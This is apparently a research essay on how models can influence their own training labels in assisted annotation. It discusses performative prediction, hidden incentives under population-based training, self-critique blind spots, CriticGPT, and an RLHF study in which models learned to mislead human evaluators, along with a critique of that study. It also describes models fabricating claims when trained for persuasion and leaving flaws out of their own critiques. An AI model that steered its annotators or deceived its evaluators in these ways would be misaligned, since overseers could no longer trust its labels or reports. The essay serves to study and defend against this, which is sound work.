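early proposals → human verdicts → AI verifiers → accepted masks → SAM 3's later loss

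For the proposals made before SAM 3 existed, this path starts from SAM 2 and the detector.

SAM 3 can also affect its training without changing any label. The team searches for images and phrases on which the current version fails. They also collect phrases for objects that aren't in the image but for which an earlier version produced a mask. The correct label for such a phrase is that nothing matches, whatever SAM 3 predicts, but the example is in the training set because SAM 3 made a mistake. A developer who checked only whether each label was independent of the model would miss this effect on the loss.

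One comparison suggests that model proposals change what people label. On the same kind of video task, annotators who started from only a phrase marked 1,700 objects, while those who used the full process of checking and correcting proposals marked 1,860. The full process took 40 percent longer. Carion and colleagues think the proposals drew attention to objects that people would have missed, but the extra checking steps could also explain part of the gain. In this case, the influence may well have improved the labels.

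Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026) announces a version of SAM 3 that is faster on video and calls it a "drop-in replacement." It repeats the description of SAM 3's data engine and describes no new way of collecting labels. The announcement was public, but an annotation tool could switch to the new version and look the same to its users. If another developer had started a labeling project with SAM 3 in that tool, the switch would update an assistant that had been frozen until then.

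### When a model scores its own outputs

Some pipelines use no human annotators. Carion and colleagues also built a dataset of 1.4 billion masks this way, with an older version of SAM 3 proposing the masks and the AI verifiers checking them. The older version had already finished when a newer SAM 3 was trained on these labels, so it could influence the newer model, but the newer model couldn't change its own labels.

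The team tested this on images of food and drink, which it had kept out of the training data for both SAM 3 and the verifiers. Labels checked only by AI eventually led to about the same accuracy as labels that people had checked and corrected, provided the team mixed in its earlier high-quality data. Without that data, the gap was larger. Labels from an earlier generation can therefore be useful, but here that depended partly on data that people had helped to correct.

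The language-model system in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, which writes research reports and scores them itself, has a much shorter loop. The unrolled diagram has two parts:

current weights → report → score → reward → new weights

current weights → scoring standard → score → reward → new weights

With SAM, the model's proposal influenced a mask, and training later scored a separate prediction, often from a different version of the model. Here the report that affects the score is also the output being scored, so the model can be rewarded immediately for a report that scores better. Each update to the shared weights can also change how the model scores its next report.

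Freezing a copy of the weights for scoring would keep the standard fixed, but the reports would still affect their own scores, as they would with a separate scoring model.

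## Does training reward the model for using the path?

A complete label path lets a model's output change its labels, but training may not reward the model for using that path. Ordinary supervised training treats each label as fixed, while other algorithms reward a model for the labels it brings about, even with the same loss formula. A developer therefore needs to check the learning algorithm as well as the causal diagram.

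### Two effects on the loss

Training usually works by gradient descent. The algorithm calculates the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. It then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

If the labels depend on the parameters θ, the derivative of the expected loss has two terms. Kehrenberg and colleagues give it in a form that simplifies to

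`d/dθ E[ℓ(z; θ)] = E[∂ℓ(z; θ)/∂θ] + E[ℓ(z; θ) × ∂log p(z; θ)/∂θ]`

Here z is a question with its label, ℓ is the loss, and p(z; θ) is the probability of z when the model has parameters θ.

The first term is the direct effect, or how the loss would change if the labels stayed the same. If the label is "the Nile", reducing the loss through this term means giving "the Nile" a higher probability. The second term is the label effect, or the change in loss caused by changes in the labels. It is negative if increasing θ makes low-loss labels more common. A model could lower its loss this way if annotators began to write labels that it already predicted well.

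Ordinary supervised training on stored labels follows only the direct effect. It treats each stored label as a constant, so it leaves out the label effect even if the model influenced what the annotator wrote. To include that effect, a developer would have to know how annotators would respond to a slightly different model. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe methods for estimating such responses from data, but a developer would have to deliberately add one to training.

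### An example where retraining finds the worse answer

Suppose a model estimates the cost of a repair, and the loss is the squared difference between its answer and the label. Annotators' unaided estimates average 10, with a variance of 16 (the average squared distance from 10). The annotators see the model's answer before labeling, and their label is a weighted average of that answer and their own estimate. They give the model's answer a weight of 0.2 if it is 10, perhaps because it looks like a round guess, and 0.8 if it is 12.

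When the model answers 10, each label is 80 percent as far from 10 as the annotator's estimate is. The estimates' average squared distance from 10 is 16, so the expected loss is 0.8² × 16, or 10.24. When the model answers 12, each label is only 20 percent as far from 12 as the annotator's estimate is. The estimates' average squared distance from 12 is 16 + 2², or 20, so the expected loss is 0.2² × 20, or 0.8.

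The model would therefore do much better by answering 12, even though the annotators' own estimates average 10. But ordinary retraining moves it away from 12. After seeing 12, annotators write labels that average 11.6. The average of a fixed set of labels minimizes squared error, so the next model answers 11.6.

The result after that depends on how annotators treat answers between 10 and 12. Suppose the weight rises evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 over that range and stays constant outside it. The table shows the first few rounds and the point that retraining approaches.

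| Model's answer | Weight annotators give it | Average label | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.80 | 11.60 | 0.80 |
| 11.60 | 0.68 | 11.09 | 1.90 |
| 11.09 | 0.53 | 10.57 | 3.85 |
| 10.57 | 0.37 | 10.21 | 6.44 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 10 | 10.24 |

Each retrained model fits the existing labels better than the last one did. For example, on the labels written after answer 12, an answer of 11.6 has an expected loss of 0.64, compared with 0.8 for 12. But the next annotators see 11.6, rely on it less and write more varied labels, so the loss rises to 1.90.

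The two terms of the derivative explain why. At an answer of 11, the weight is 0.5 and the labels average 10.5. The direct effect is +1, so lowering the answer would reduce the loss on the existing labels. The label effect is −5.6, because a higher answer would make annotators rely on the model more. The sum is −4.6, so raising the answer would reduce the loss when both effects are counted. Ordinary training uses only the direct effect, so it lowers the answer.

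### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, contrast performatively stable models, which retraining leaves unchanged, with performatively optimal ones, which have the lowest loss once their effect on the data counts too. If D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, then

`stable: θ_S minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] when z comes from D(θ_S)`

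`optimal: θ_O minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] when z comes from D(θ)`

The search in the first line compares all models on the same data, while the search in the second evaluates each model on the data that model would produce.

If the model can give any number in the repair example, the only stable answer is 10. The optimal answer, meaning the one that best exploits the annotators, is 12. If the form accepted only 10 or 12, then 12 would also be stable, because the labels average 11.6 when the model answers 12, and 11.6 is closer to 12 than to 10. A model that started at 12 would stay there through any amount of ordinary retraining. So the fact that a model gives the optimal answer doesn't prove that training rewarded it for influencing its annotators.

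Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. For example, the chance of heads might be 60 percent plus 0.3 times the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent. Repeated retraining then settles on a forecast of about 64.3 percent, which matches the resulting chance of heads. The optimal forecast is 75 percent, even though the chance of heads is then only 67.5 percent. This forecast has a slightly lower expected squared error (0.225 instead of 0.230) because it makes the coin easier to predict.

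The two forecasts are nearly the same when the influence is weak. Replacing 0.3 with 0.01 gives about 60.1 percent for the stable forecast and 60.2 percent for the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result for well-behaved losses, so an algorithm that exploits the path gains little when the model rarely affects its labels.

With stronger influence, retraining can end at the worst model instead of the best. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove this in *Outside the Echo Chamber* with a one-parameter example. For one choice of numbers, each retraining multiplies the parameter by 0.75, and the expected loss is −0.25 times the parameter's square. Starting from 4, the parameter falls to 3 and then 2.25, while the loss rises from −4 to −2.25 and then about −1.27. The loss approaches 0, the highest possible in this example.

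The repair example follows the same pattern between 10 and 12, where 10 has the highest expected loss. Miller and colleagues argue that to find the optimal model, a learner has to anticipate its effects on the data instead of retraining until nothing changes. In assisted labeling, a developer would usually prefer the stable answer, even though it has a higher loss in the repair example, because it matches what annotators would write on average without help.

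### Training on rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to produce outputs that earned high rewards. One standard method, REINFORCE, multiplies the reward for each output by the derivative of that output's log probability. This resembles the label effect, but we can use REINFORCE without knowing how annotators respond to the model. If the reward depends on a label that the output influenced, the reward already reflects that influence.

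Suppose the repair model answers 10 half the time and 12 the other half. An annotator sees each answer and then writes a label, and the reward is the negative squared error. The average reward is −10.24 for answer 10 and −0.8 for answer 12, so training makes 12 more common.

Now suppose the developer stores these labels and scores each new answer against one chosen at random. Half of the labels come from annotators who saw 10 and half from annotators who saw 12, whichever answer the model now gives. The expected loss is 6.72 for answer 10 and 7.52 for answer 12, so training favours 10. The labels are the same in both cases, but in the first case each answer is scored against the label it helped to produce.

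Reward-based training doesn't always reinforce the output that influenced the label. If an annotator reads a chat reply in March and the developer rewards a separate answer in April, the reward makes the April answer more likely. It reinforces the March reply only if the algorithm treats both as part of the same episode, or if making the April answer more likely also makes the March reply more likely because they share weights.

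The link is more direct when annotators rate the model's answers with an assistant's help. An answer that persuades the assistant can earn a higher rating, and training then makes that answer more likely. No one has to program the model to look for persuasive answers, but it must produce one at least occasionally. If a repair model always answered 10, annotators would never rate an answer of 12, so training could not reinforce it.

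### Hidden and revealed incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested which learning algorithms exploit their influence on their own data. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data that the algorithm's own behaviour causes.

"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" calls an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it performs the behaviour. It may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because, for example, it has too little data or another strategy works better.

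In the repair example, the incentive to answer 12 is always present. Repeated retraining does not respond to it, but reward-based training that credits each answer with its own label does. Similarly, a control incentive can exist in theory without the learning algorithm ever acting on it.

In a complicated system, it's hard to tell whether an incentive is hidden from the learner or the learner has just failed to exploit it. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two "unit tests", tasks so simple that they expected a learner to pursue any incentive revealed to it.

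In the supervised learning test, the learner predicts two random numbers in each round. Both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round, which makes it easy to predict. If the first number normally has a variance of 1, a prediction just above 0.5 adds slightly more than 0.25 to the expected loss in the current round and reduces the expected loss in the next round by 1. A learner fails the test to the extent that it accepts a higher loss now to get a lower one in the next round.

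The reinforcement learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous choice. Its reward depends on both choices:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −0.5. The researchers set the learning algorithm to maximise only the current reward, so a learner passes if it mostly defects and fails if it mostly cooperates.

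Ordinary learners passed both tests and almost never exploited their influence on later rounds. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. But with large populations and frequent copying, the learners often failed.

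The researchers kept the loss and the rewards the same but added population-based training, a second process that selected learners by their results. Those results included the benefits of earlier choices, so a learner that happened to cooperate could earn more in the next round, and the process could then copy it.

The same could happen in labeling. Suppose a company trains several repair models, each with its own annotators, and every week copies the model with the lowest loss on its own labels. A model that answers 12 has a loss of 0.8, and one that answers 10 has a loss of 10.24. The company would copy the first, even though each model's own training pulls its answer towards 10.

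### Mistaking a correlation for a good choice

Population-based training failed the reinforcement learning test even when it copied learners after every round. Each selection then depended on a single reward, so optimizing for rewards in later rounds can't explain the failure. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method also picked up a correlation between cooperation and current reward. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current reward tends to be higher.

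They tested the two explanations separately. First, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop of REINFORCE that maximised total reward over one or more rounds. Learners again cooperated, but only when the total covered more than one round, as the first explanation predicts.

To test the second, they used Q-learning with no outer loop. The learner estimated only each action's average immediate reward, and it chose its action at random 10 percent of the time. When a learner keeps repeating an action, most of its defections follow other defections and earn −0.5, while most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0. Cooperation can then look about as good as defection on average, even though defecting would earn 0.5 more in any given round.

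Q-learning failed in 3 of the 5 runs in the main experiment, cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. It failed in 10 of a larger set of 30 runs that included those five. These failures depended on a starting point the researchers chose by hand. They gave the learner an invented memory of defecting after a defection, and set its supposed previous choice to cooperation. Without this starting point, it always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of failure is possible, but gives little evidence of how common it would be.

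Assisted labeling could produce a similar correlation if annotators consult the newest checkpoint each week. When the checkpoint gives 12 in chat, the labels cluster near 12, and a scored answer of 12 has an average loss of 0.8. When it gives 10 in chat, a scored answer of 10 has an average loss of 10.24. If the model's chat replies and scored answers usually agree, an algorithm that averaged each answer's loss over many weeks would favour 12, even though the scored answers never affected the labels.

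### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping. It moves each learner to a different copy of the task after every step, so any benefit from its choice goes to the next learner to use the copy it left. Population-based training is then less likely to favour the learner that made the choice.

Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners in both unit tests, with some exceptions in small populations. Ten learners with copying after every round still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. All of the Q-learning runs with context swapping passed.

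For the repair models, context swapping would mean scoring each model on labels from annotators who had seen a different model's answers. If half the models answered 10 and half answered 12, and the company scored all of them on the combined labels, answer 10 would have the lower loss (6.72 against 7.52, as in the shuffled example). The models would still affect the labels, but the company would no longer be more likely to keep a model just because its annotators had followed its answers.

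Context swapping didn't work in a more complicated simulation of a news recommender. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article, and the recommender learns to predict which article a user will click. Showing a user an article increases their interest in its topic, and how much they like the article affects how often that type of user returns. The recommender can therefore become more accurate by learning to predict clicks better, or by changing the users so that their clicks are easier to predict.

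Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and shifted the mix of users faster. A single type of user typically dominated after a few hundred steps.

More accurate recommenders might cause more change simply as a by-product, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the two methods at the same accuracy. Below 60 percent accuracy, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, and above 60 percent it caused more. They suggest that only fairly capable recommenders could exploit the incentive that population-based training revealed.

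Adding context swapping to population-based training made no significant difference to how quickly or how far the users changed. The researchers think this is because the copies of the simulation diverge, so behaviour that works in one may not work in another. Groups of annotators could also diverge if some came to trust the assistant more than others did.

The simulation is crude, as the researchers acknowledge, and they built the users' reactions into it, so it can't show how much real users or annotators would change. It does support a narrower point, important for labeling, that a change in the training method can lead a model to exploit its influence even if nobody changes what the loss measures.

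### Would the model adapt if its influence changed?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt if its actions had different effects. This suggests a way to check whether training exploits the label path. Researchers can change how annotators respond to the model, train it again, and see whether its answers change.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right to find cheese. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. If someone starts putting the cheese on the left 90 percent of the time, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will go left. Moving the cheese just once, after the mouse has finished learning, would reveal nothing because the mouse couldn't know about the change. A test of labeling likewise has to change the annotators' behaviour throughout training.

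In the repair example, suppose the annotators now give every answer a weight of 0.2. The optimal answer changes from 12 to 10, and a model trained on rewards for its own labels would learn to give 10 instead of 12. Repeated retraining would settle on 10 both before and after the change, so a model trained that way doesn't adapt to its influence on the labels.

A model's answers can change even when training doesn't reward it for using the path. In the coin example, repeated retraining settles on 60 percent if forecasts have no influence and 64.3 percent if they do. The forecast changes because the data have changed, although nothing selected it for its effect on the coin. A learner that optimised over its influence would move to 75 percent. To tell whether training rewards using the path, we can therefore compare the observed change with the change that ordinary retraining would produce by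 itself.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies agents correctly under several assumptions, including that agents choose the best policy in every situation they face. Repeated retraining violates this assumption in the coin example, so a yes-or-no version of the test can mislead.

### Can training on single episodes produce a model that plans across them?

An episode is one round of training, such as a question, an answer and a score. Even if the algorithm scores each episode separately, it might produce a model that tries to improve its results in later episodes. Researchers debated this in the replies to Wei Dai's 2019 post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*.

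When Alex Turner raised an objection about tampering, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that gradient descent wouldn't optimise for tampering. He thought the worry belonged under inner alignment, the problem of making sure a trained model's own goal matches the objective developers used to train it.

Dai pointed out that a model that tries to match the label and one that tries to lower the calculated loss would behave identically in any training episode without tampering, so the scores couldn't distinguish them. He also noticed that even a model that tries only to match the label could try to change it, a problem that applies directly to assisted labeling. To avoid this, developers would need a model that acts as though it can't influence the label even when it can, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

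A commenter called Ofer gave an example of an algorithm that scores one episode at a time but still favours planning ahead. The algorithm replaces all of a model's parameters with random ones if the model fails an episode, and leaves them unchanged if it succeeds. A model that succeeds 90 percent of the time lasts about 10 episodes on average. A model that acts to make its later episodes easier, and so succeeds 99 percent of the time, lasts about 100. So after a long run, the algorithm is more likely to have kept a model that helps itself in future episodes.

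Dai replied that the argument doesn't apply to gradient descent, because the gradient for the current episode should push a model away from accepting a higher loss now to lower its loss later. For example, when the repair model answers 12, the labels average 11.6, so training lowers the answer. Ofer agreed about gradient descent but still thought the argument might apply to evolutionary algorithms, which keep and copy successful models.

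Experiments by Krueger and colleagues support both parts of that conclusion. Learners that used ordinary gradient-based training passed the unit tests, but adding a process that copied successful learners often made them fail.

Christiano also said that most algorithms in common use are known to optimise the reward within each episode, at least roughly. Dai asked how anyone could tell whether a new algorithm does so without simulating it. Christiano knew of no mechanical test, but suggested asking whether the algorithm would make a policy more likely to survive because the policy leads to high rewards in future episodes. Ofer's algorithm clearly would, but he saw no obvious way that ordinary reinforcement learning could.

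Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, thought that ordinary training could still produce a model that plans across episodes, even without rewarding such planning. A model that has goals about the future in general might be simpler, or easier for training to find, than one that has goals only about the current episode. Population-based training does reward such planning directly, so he regarded that case as a flaw in the training objective.

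Dai doubted this. He argued that a model's parameters probably control how far ahead it optimizes, so gradient descent should keep reducing that distance until the model optimizes only for the current episode. Hubinger answered that reinforcement learning already trains models to optimize for later steps within an episode, and that the boundary between episodes is artificial. If a model's actions in one episode can affect the next, as they can in the real world, it might naturally keep optimizing past the boundary. Dai replied that he had been thinking of supervised learning, where an episode may have no later steps to optimize for.

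The unit tests can't settle this disagreement. In the reinforcement learning test, for example, a single number determined how likely the learner was to defect. The learner couldn't represent a plan, so its success is little evidence of what a large model might learn.

Assisted labeling also weakens Dai's argument about gradient descent, because influencing a label may not increase the model's loss in the current episode. Suppose the repair model replies 12 in the annotator's chat window but answers 11.6 when it is scored in training. Its expected loss is 0.64, lower than if it gave 12 both times. Training on stored labels pushes the scored answer towards 11.6 but doesn't directly reward or penalise the chat reply. It could still change the reply indirectly, since the same weights produce both outputs. But if the model had already learned to treat the two situations differently, gradient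 descent might leave the influential reply in place without having rewarded it.

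## Can the model predict or shape what the assistant says?

A model can score well on assisted labels by predicting the assistant's answers or by shaping them. Prediction works whenever the answers follow a pattern, but shaping requires the model's outputs to reach the assistant.

Suppose an unrelated chatbot always gets a certain kind of yes-or-no question wrong. Annotators adopt its answer 70 percent of the time and otherwise answer correctly 90 percent of the time, so 73 percent of the labels on these questions are wrong (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1). A model would therefore match 73 percent of the labels by making the chatbot's mistake, but only 27 percent by answering correctly.

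Ordinary training would teach the model this mistake, although its outputs can't affect the chatbot. The model wouldn't need to see the chatbot's replies, because the labels contain the pattern. If the chatbot's developer then corrected the mistake, 97 percent of new labels would be right, and the model would match 3 percent of them. It couldn't make the chatbot repeat the mistake.

The trained model can shape the assistant's answers most directly if it is also the assistant, or if the assistant reads the trained model's answer while advising the annotator.

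### What the model would need to know

A model would need to know three things to use a route deliberately: that an annotator or their assistant will read its output, which answers they accept most readily, and that the resulting label will enter its own training. It would also need a goal that the label serves. A model that lacked any of these might still influence labels, but without planning to.

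A causal diagram can show the first requirement. Everitt and colleagues say a variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy would decide differently after some change to that variable. Here, the variable is whether the user is an annotator. For it to have a response incentive, a directed path must lead from it to the model's reply through something useful that the model observes. Annotators provide such a clue when they paste in the exact wording of a labeling form. If their messages look like everyone else's, the model can't treat them differently.

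A model that can't recognise annotators could still influence its training labels by giving everyone the same reply. In the earlier example with uneven adoption rates, switching from answer 1 to answer 0 raised the match rate from 68.5 to 89 percent. Suppose answer 0 scores 5 points lower than answer 1 with ordinary users. A model that can recognise annotators does best by giving answer 0 only to them. Without that ability, it does better giving everyone answer 0 instead of answer 1 only if annotators send more than about 20 percent of the messages.

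Reinforcement learning can find a way to influence the assistant by trial and error, without the model knowing beforehand how to do it. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded two small Qwen3 models only for how far they shifted a receiver's belief. With a stubborn receiver, the larger model's shift rose from 0.37 to 0.86. On one set of test cases, fabricated claims rose from about 1 per game to more than 6 after 100 training steps.

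Fabrication wasn't explicitly rewarded, so training apparently made it more common because it was persuasive. But persuasion was the task, so it was obvious how to earn the reward. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce harmful versions of a known strategy, but weaker evidence that it would produce a strategy nobody had pointed out.

### When the assistant reads the answer being judged

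If an assistant reads the answers being judged, the model can influence its own ratings through the assistant. The model can also influence them without an assistant, because the annotators read the same answers. Label independence fails by design, because a rating that didn't depend on the answer would be useless. The important question is whether the model gains more by being correct or by seeming correct, and the assistant can shift this in either direction.

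Suppose annotators working alone approve 80 percent of correct answers and 70 percent of plausible wrong ones. One assistant points out the error in 60 percent of wrong answers, which annotators then reject, and doesn't comment on the rest. Another misses the same errors as the trained model and endorses every answer, and annotators accept its judgment half the time.

| Assistant | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Gain from being correct |
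|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Exposes 60% of errors | 80% | 28% | 52 points |
| Endorses every answer | 90% | 85% | 5 points |

The first assistant makes it much harder to get a mistake approved. The second makes annotators more generous overall and halves the reward for being right.

### Critiques from the model that wrote the answer

The idea of having a model criticise its own answers for annotators predates ChatGPT. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained one OpenAI model both to summarise some aspect of a text and to point out flaws in such summaries. They then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model.

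People who saw the model's critiques found about 50 percent more flaws. When the model had written the summary itself, they found flaws in 78 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent for people working alone. The critiques also lowered the average rating of the model's own summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Some of those extra flaws might have been false alarms that people accepted. To check, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Reviewers found the flaw 27 percent of the time without assistance and 45 percent with it. The writers judged about the same share of criticisms valid whether the reviewers had assistance (71 percent) or not (73 percent).

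Annotators relied heavily on the model's words, editing only 15 percent of the critiques they used. The model also seemed to leave some flaws out of its critiques. Letting the model judge whether each of its answers contained a flaw led to better choices among them than having people rely on its critiques. This gap did not appear to narrow in larger models.

Saunders and colleagues trained their model on human demonstrations, and they didn't know whether critiques would keep improving if reinforcement learning trained both the answers and the critiques. This gap matters for assisted labeling because training could raise the answers' ratings by making the critiques milder. That could happen if the same weights produce both and the algorithm rewards each critique according to the rating of the answer it criticises.

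In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a separate critic, CriticGPT, from the same checkpoint as the version of ChatGPT whose code it reviewed. Despite this shared origin, CriticGPT found more deliberately inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each example.

The researchers also ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic claimed to find a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24 percent of cases. When people reviewed answers a second time without critiques, they did so in only 6 percent of cases.

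The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24 percent covers only answers that the critic had flagged. If it had flagged half of all answers, its critiques would have led to lower ratings for 12 percent of the total. Some of the lower ratings may also have been mistakes, because CriticGPT sometimes invented bugs. Contractors working with it reported more imaginary or trivial problems than those working alone, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself.

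McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may replace some human biases with new ones that are consistent across labels, which could harm later training. Random mistakes by many annotators partly cancel out, but a model can learn a mistake that the same critic repeats thousands of times. Both teams' results show that critiques can improve ratings, but neither team trained a new model on the assisted ratings, so the results don't show how a model would adapt to those ratings.

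### When advice helps and when it misleads

More recent research has tested how much of the assistant's reasoning annotators should see. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists model-written critiques as one way to help annotators, but warns that an annotator given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at the same company. Raters checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and an AI fact-checker checked the same sentences using web searches. One group of raters worked alone, and nine others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. The fact-checker was right on 60.5 percent of them, while unaided raters averaged 69.3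 percent.

When the fact-checker was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were 86 percent accurate, compared with 71.3 percent for those working alone. When it was wrong, raters who saw all three did significantly worse than those working alone. Raters who saw only its search results and quotations were 79.3 percent accurate when it was right and 64.0 percent when it was wrong, slightly above the 61.5 percent for those working alone. This was the only format that improved accuracy when the fact-checker was right without reducing it when the fact-checker was wrong.

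The benefit disappeared as raters gained experience. By a later round, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Evidence alone no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the full output with the fact-checker's confidence made raters less accurate. A format that improves labels early in a project may therefore make them worse later.

Jain and colleagues got their best overall accuracy, 91.3 percent, by accepting the fact-checking assistant's verdict when it was confident and sending only the 280 difficult sentences to raters who saw the evidence. With this method, the assistant alone labels about 85 percent of the sentences, so if it confidently endorsed a false claim, no rater would review it.

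*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also found that people struggle to tell good suggestions from bad ones. On 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, participants' answers matched its suggestion 77 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 61 percent when it was wrong. The 61 percent overstates the AI's influence because it includes participants who might have chosen the same wrong answer without help. On the questions the AI got wrong, assisted participants were no less accurate than unassisted ones.

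### Does a model overlook its own mistakes?

*RealCritic* (2025) distinguishes self-critique, where a model reviews its own answer, from cross-critique, where it reviews another model's. In self-critique, the reviewer has the same knowledge and potential biases as the writer. If a model answers "the Amazon" because it believes that is true, a second copy will probably agree.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the same error when it came from outside. The average "blind spot" was 64.5 percent. This may matter less for assisted labeling than the figure suggests, because an annotator who pastes an answer into a new chat presents it as outside text, even if the same weights wrote it. The models in the experiment caught some of their own natural errors when researchers presented them as outside text.

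Other evidence suggests the weakness can remain. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models find faulty steps in reasoning about audio recordings. All but two models were worse at judging their own reasoning than other models' reasoning, and the gap was large for some of the best critics. It isn't clear how far this applies to written answers.

Comparisons between a model and a stronger judge are harder to interpret. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), judges chose between an answer revised with a user's feedback and one revised without it, in cases where the first should win. The small model Qwen3-8B chose correctly for 67.6 percent of its own revisions, while the much stronger Gemini-3.1-Pro chose correctly for 80.8 percent of them. On Gemini-3-Flash's revisions, Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Pro scored almost the same (54.4 and 54.6 percent).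 The gap for Qwen3-8B could reflect its weaker judgement. The Gemini-3-Flash result suggests that a capable outside judge can share a model's blind spots.

A second review by the same model can still be useful. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that 52.2 percent of the distinct problems reported across two such reviews appeared in both. The rest appeared in only one, so a developer could learn something by running the same critic twice. But a second run wouldn't reveal errors that the model always misses.

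The same paper cites a 2024 result by Panickssery and colleagues that language models favour text they generated. This matters most when annotators choose between the trained model's answer and another model's. Suppose annotators would choose each equally often on their own, but an assistant running on the trained model's weights recommends its own answer 60 percent of the time. If annotators adopt the recommendation 70 percent of the time and otherwise decide for themselves, the trained model's answer wins 57 percent of comparisons instead of 50.

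A model can favour its own text without recognising it. The text may resemble what the model would rate as a good answer, which could also explain why judges favour student models trained on the judges' outputs. To test recognition, researchers would have to ask the model which of several equally good texts it wrote. The experiments above measured only preference and accuracy, so they don't show whether the models recognised whose work they were judging.

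They also don't show whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than others can. A fair test would compare its forecasts of its own replies with forecasts from a second model that had studied many of its earlier replies. If the first model's forecasts were more accurate, that would suggest it has some information about itself beyond what an observer could learn. But a model doesn't need such information to predict an assistant with the same weights, because it can often answer the question itself and predict that the assistant will give the same answer.

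### Winning approval without being correct

Annotators' approval can reward a model for being convincing, even when they work without an AI assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to imitate people's judgements and then train the main model to score highly on it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes a model's mistakes harder to catch in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

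The researchers trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 minutes to judge each program. The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model specific to the task and one with a reward model based on general preferences.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
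|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Some wrong programs passed every test the human evaluators wrote, although training had used different tests. Evaluators seemed to try at least as hard, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

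Part of the set-up behind these results was unrealistic, so they are weaker evidence than they appear that training on approval teaches a model to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 percent of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it.

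Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, using a newer model, the full stories and some smaller changes, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy barely improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full stories made a large difference to learning, but they weren't the only reason the original result disappeared.

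They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the human evaluations, so they haven't shown that the effect is absent in every setting. They also accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead people, and say this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. They criticize the original experiment for revealing little about how strongly ordinary training on annotators' feedback has this effect.

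The flaw they found could easily recur in assisted labeling. If an annotator pastes an answer into a chatbot without the source document, the chatbot can judge only whether the answer sounds right. Its advice would then also favor plausible answers, even if the chatbot shared none of the trained model's biases.

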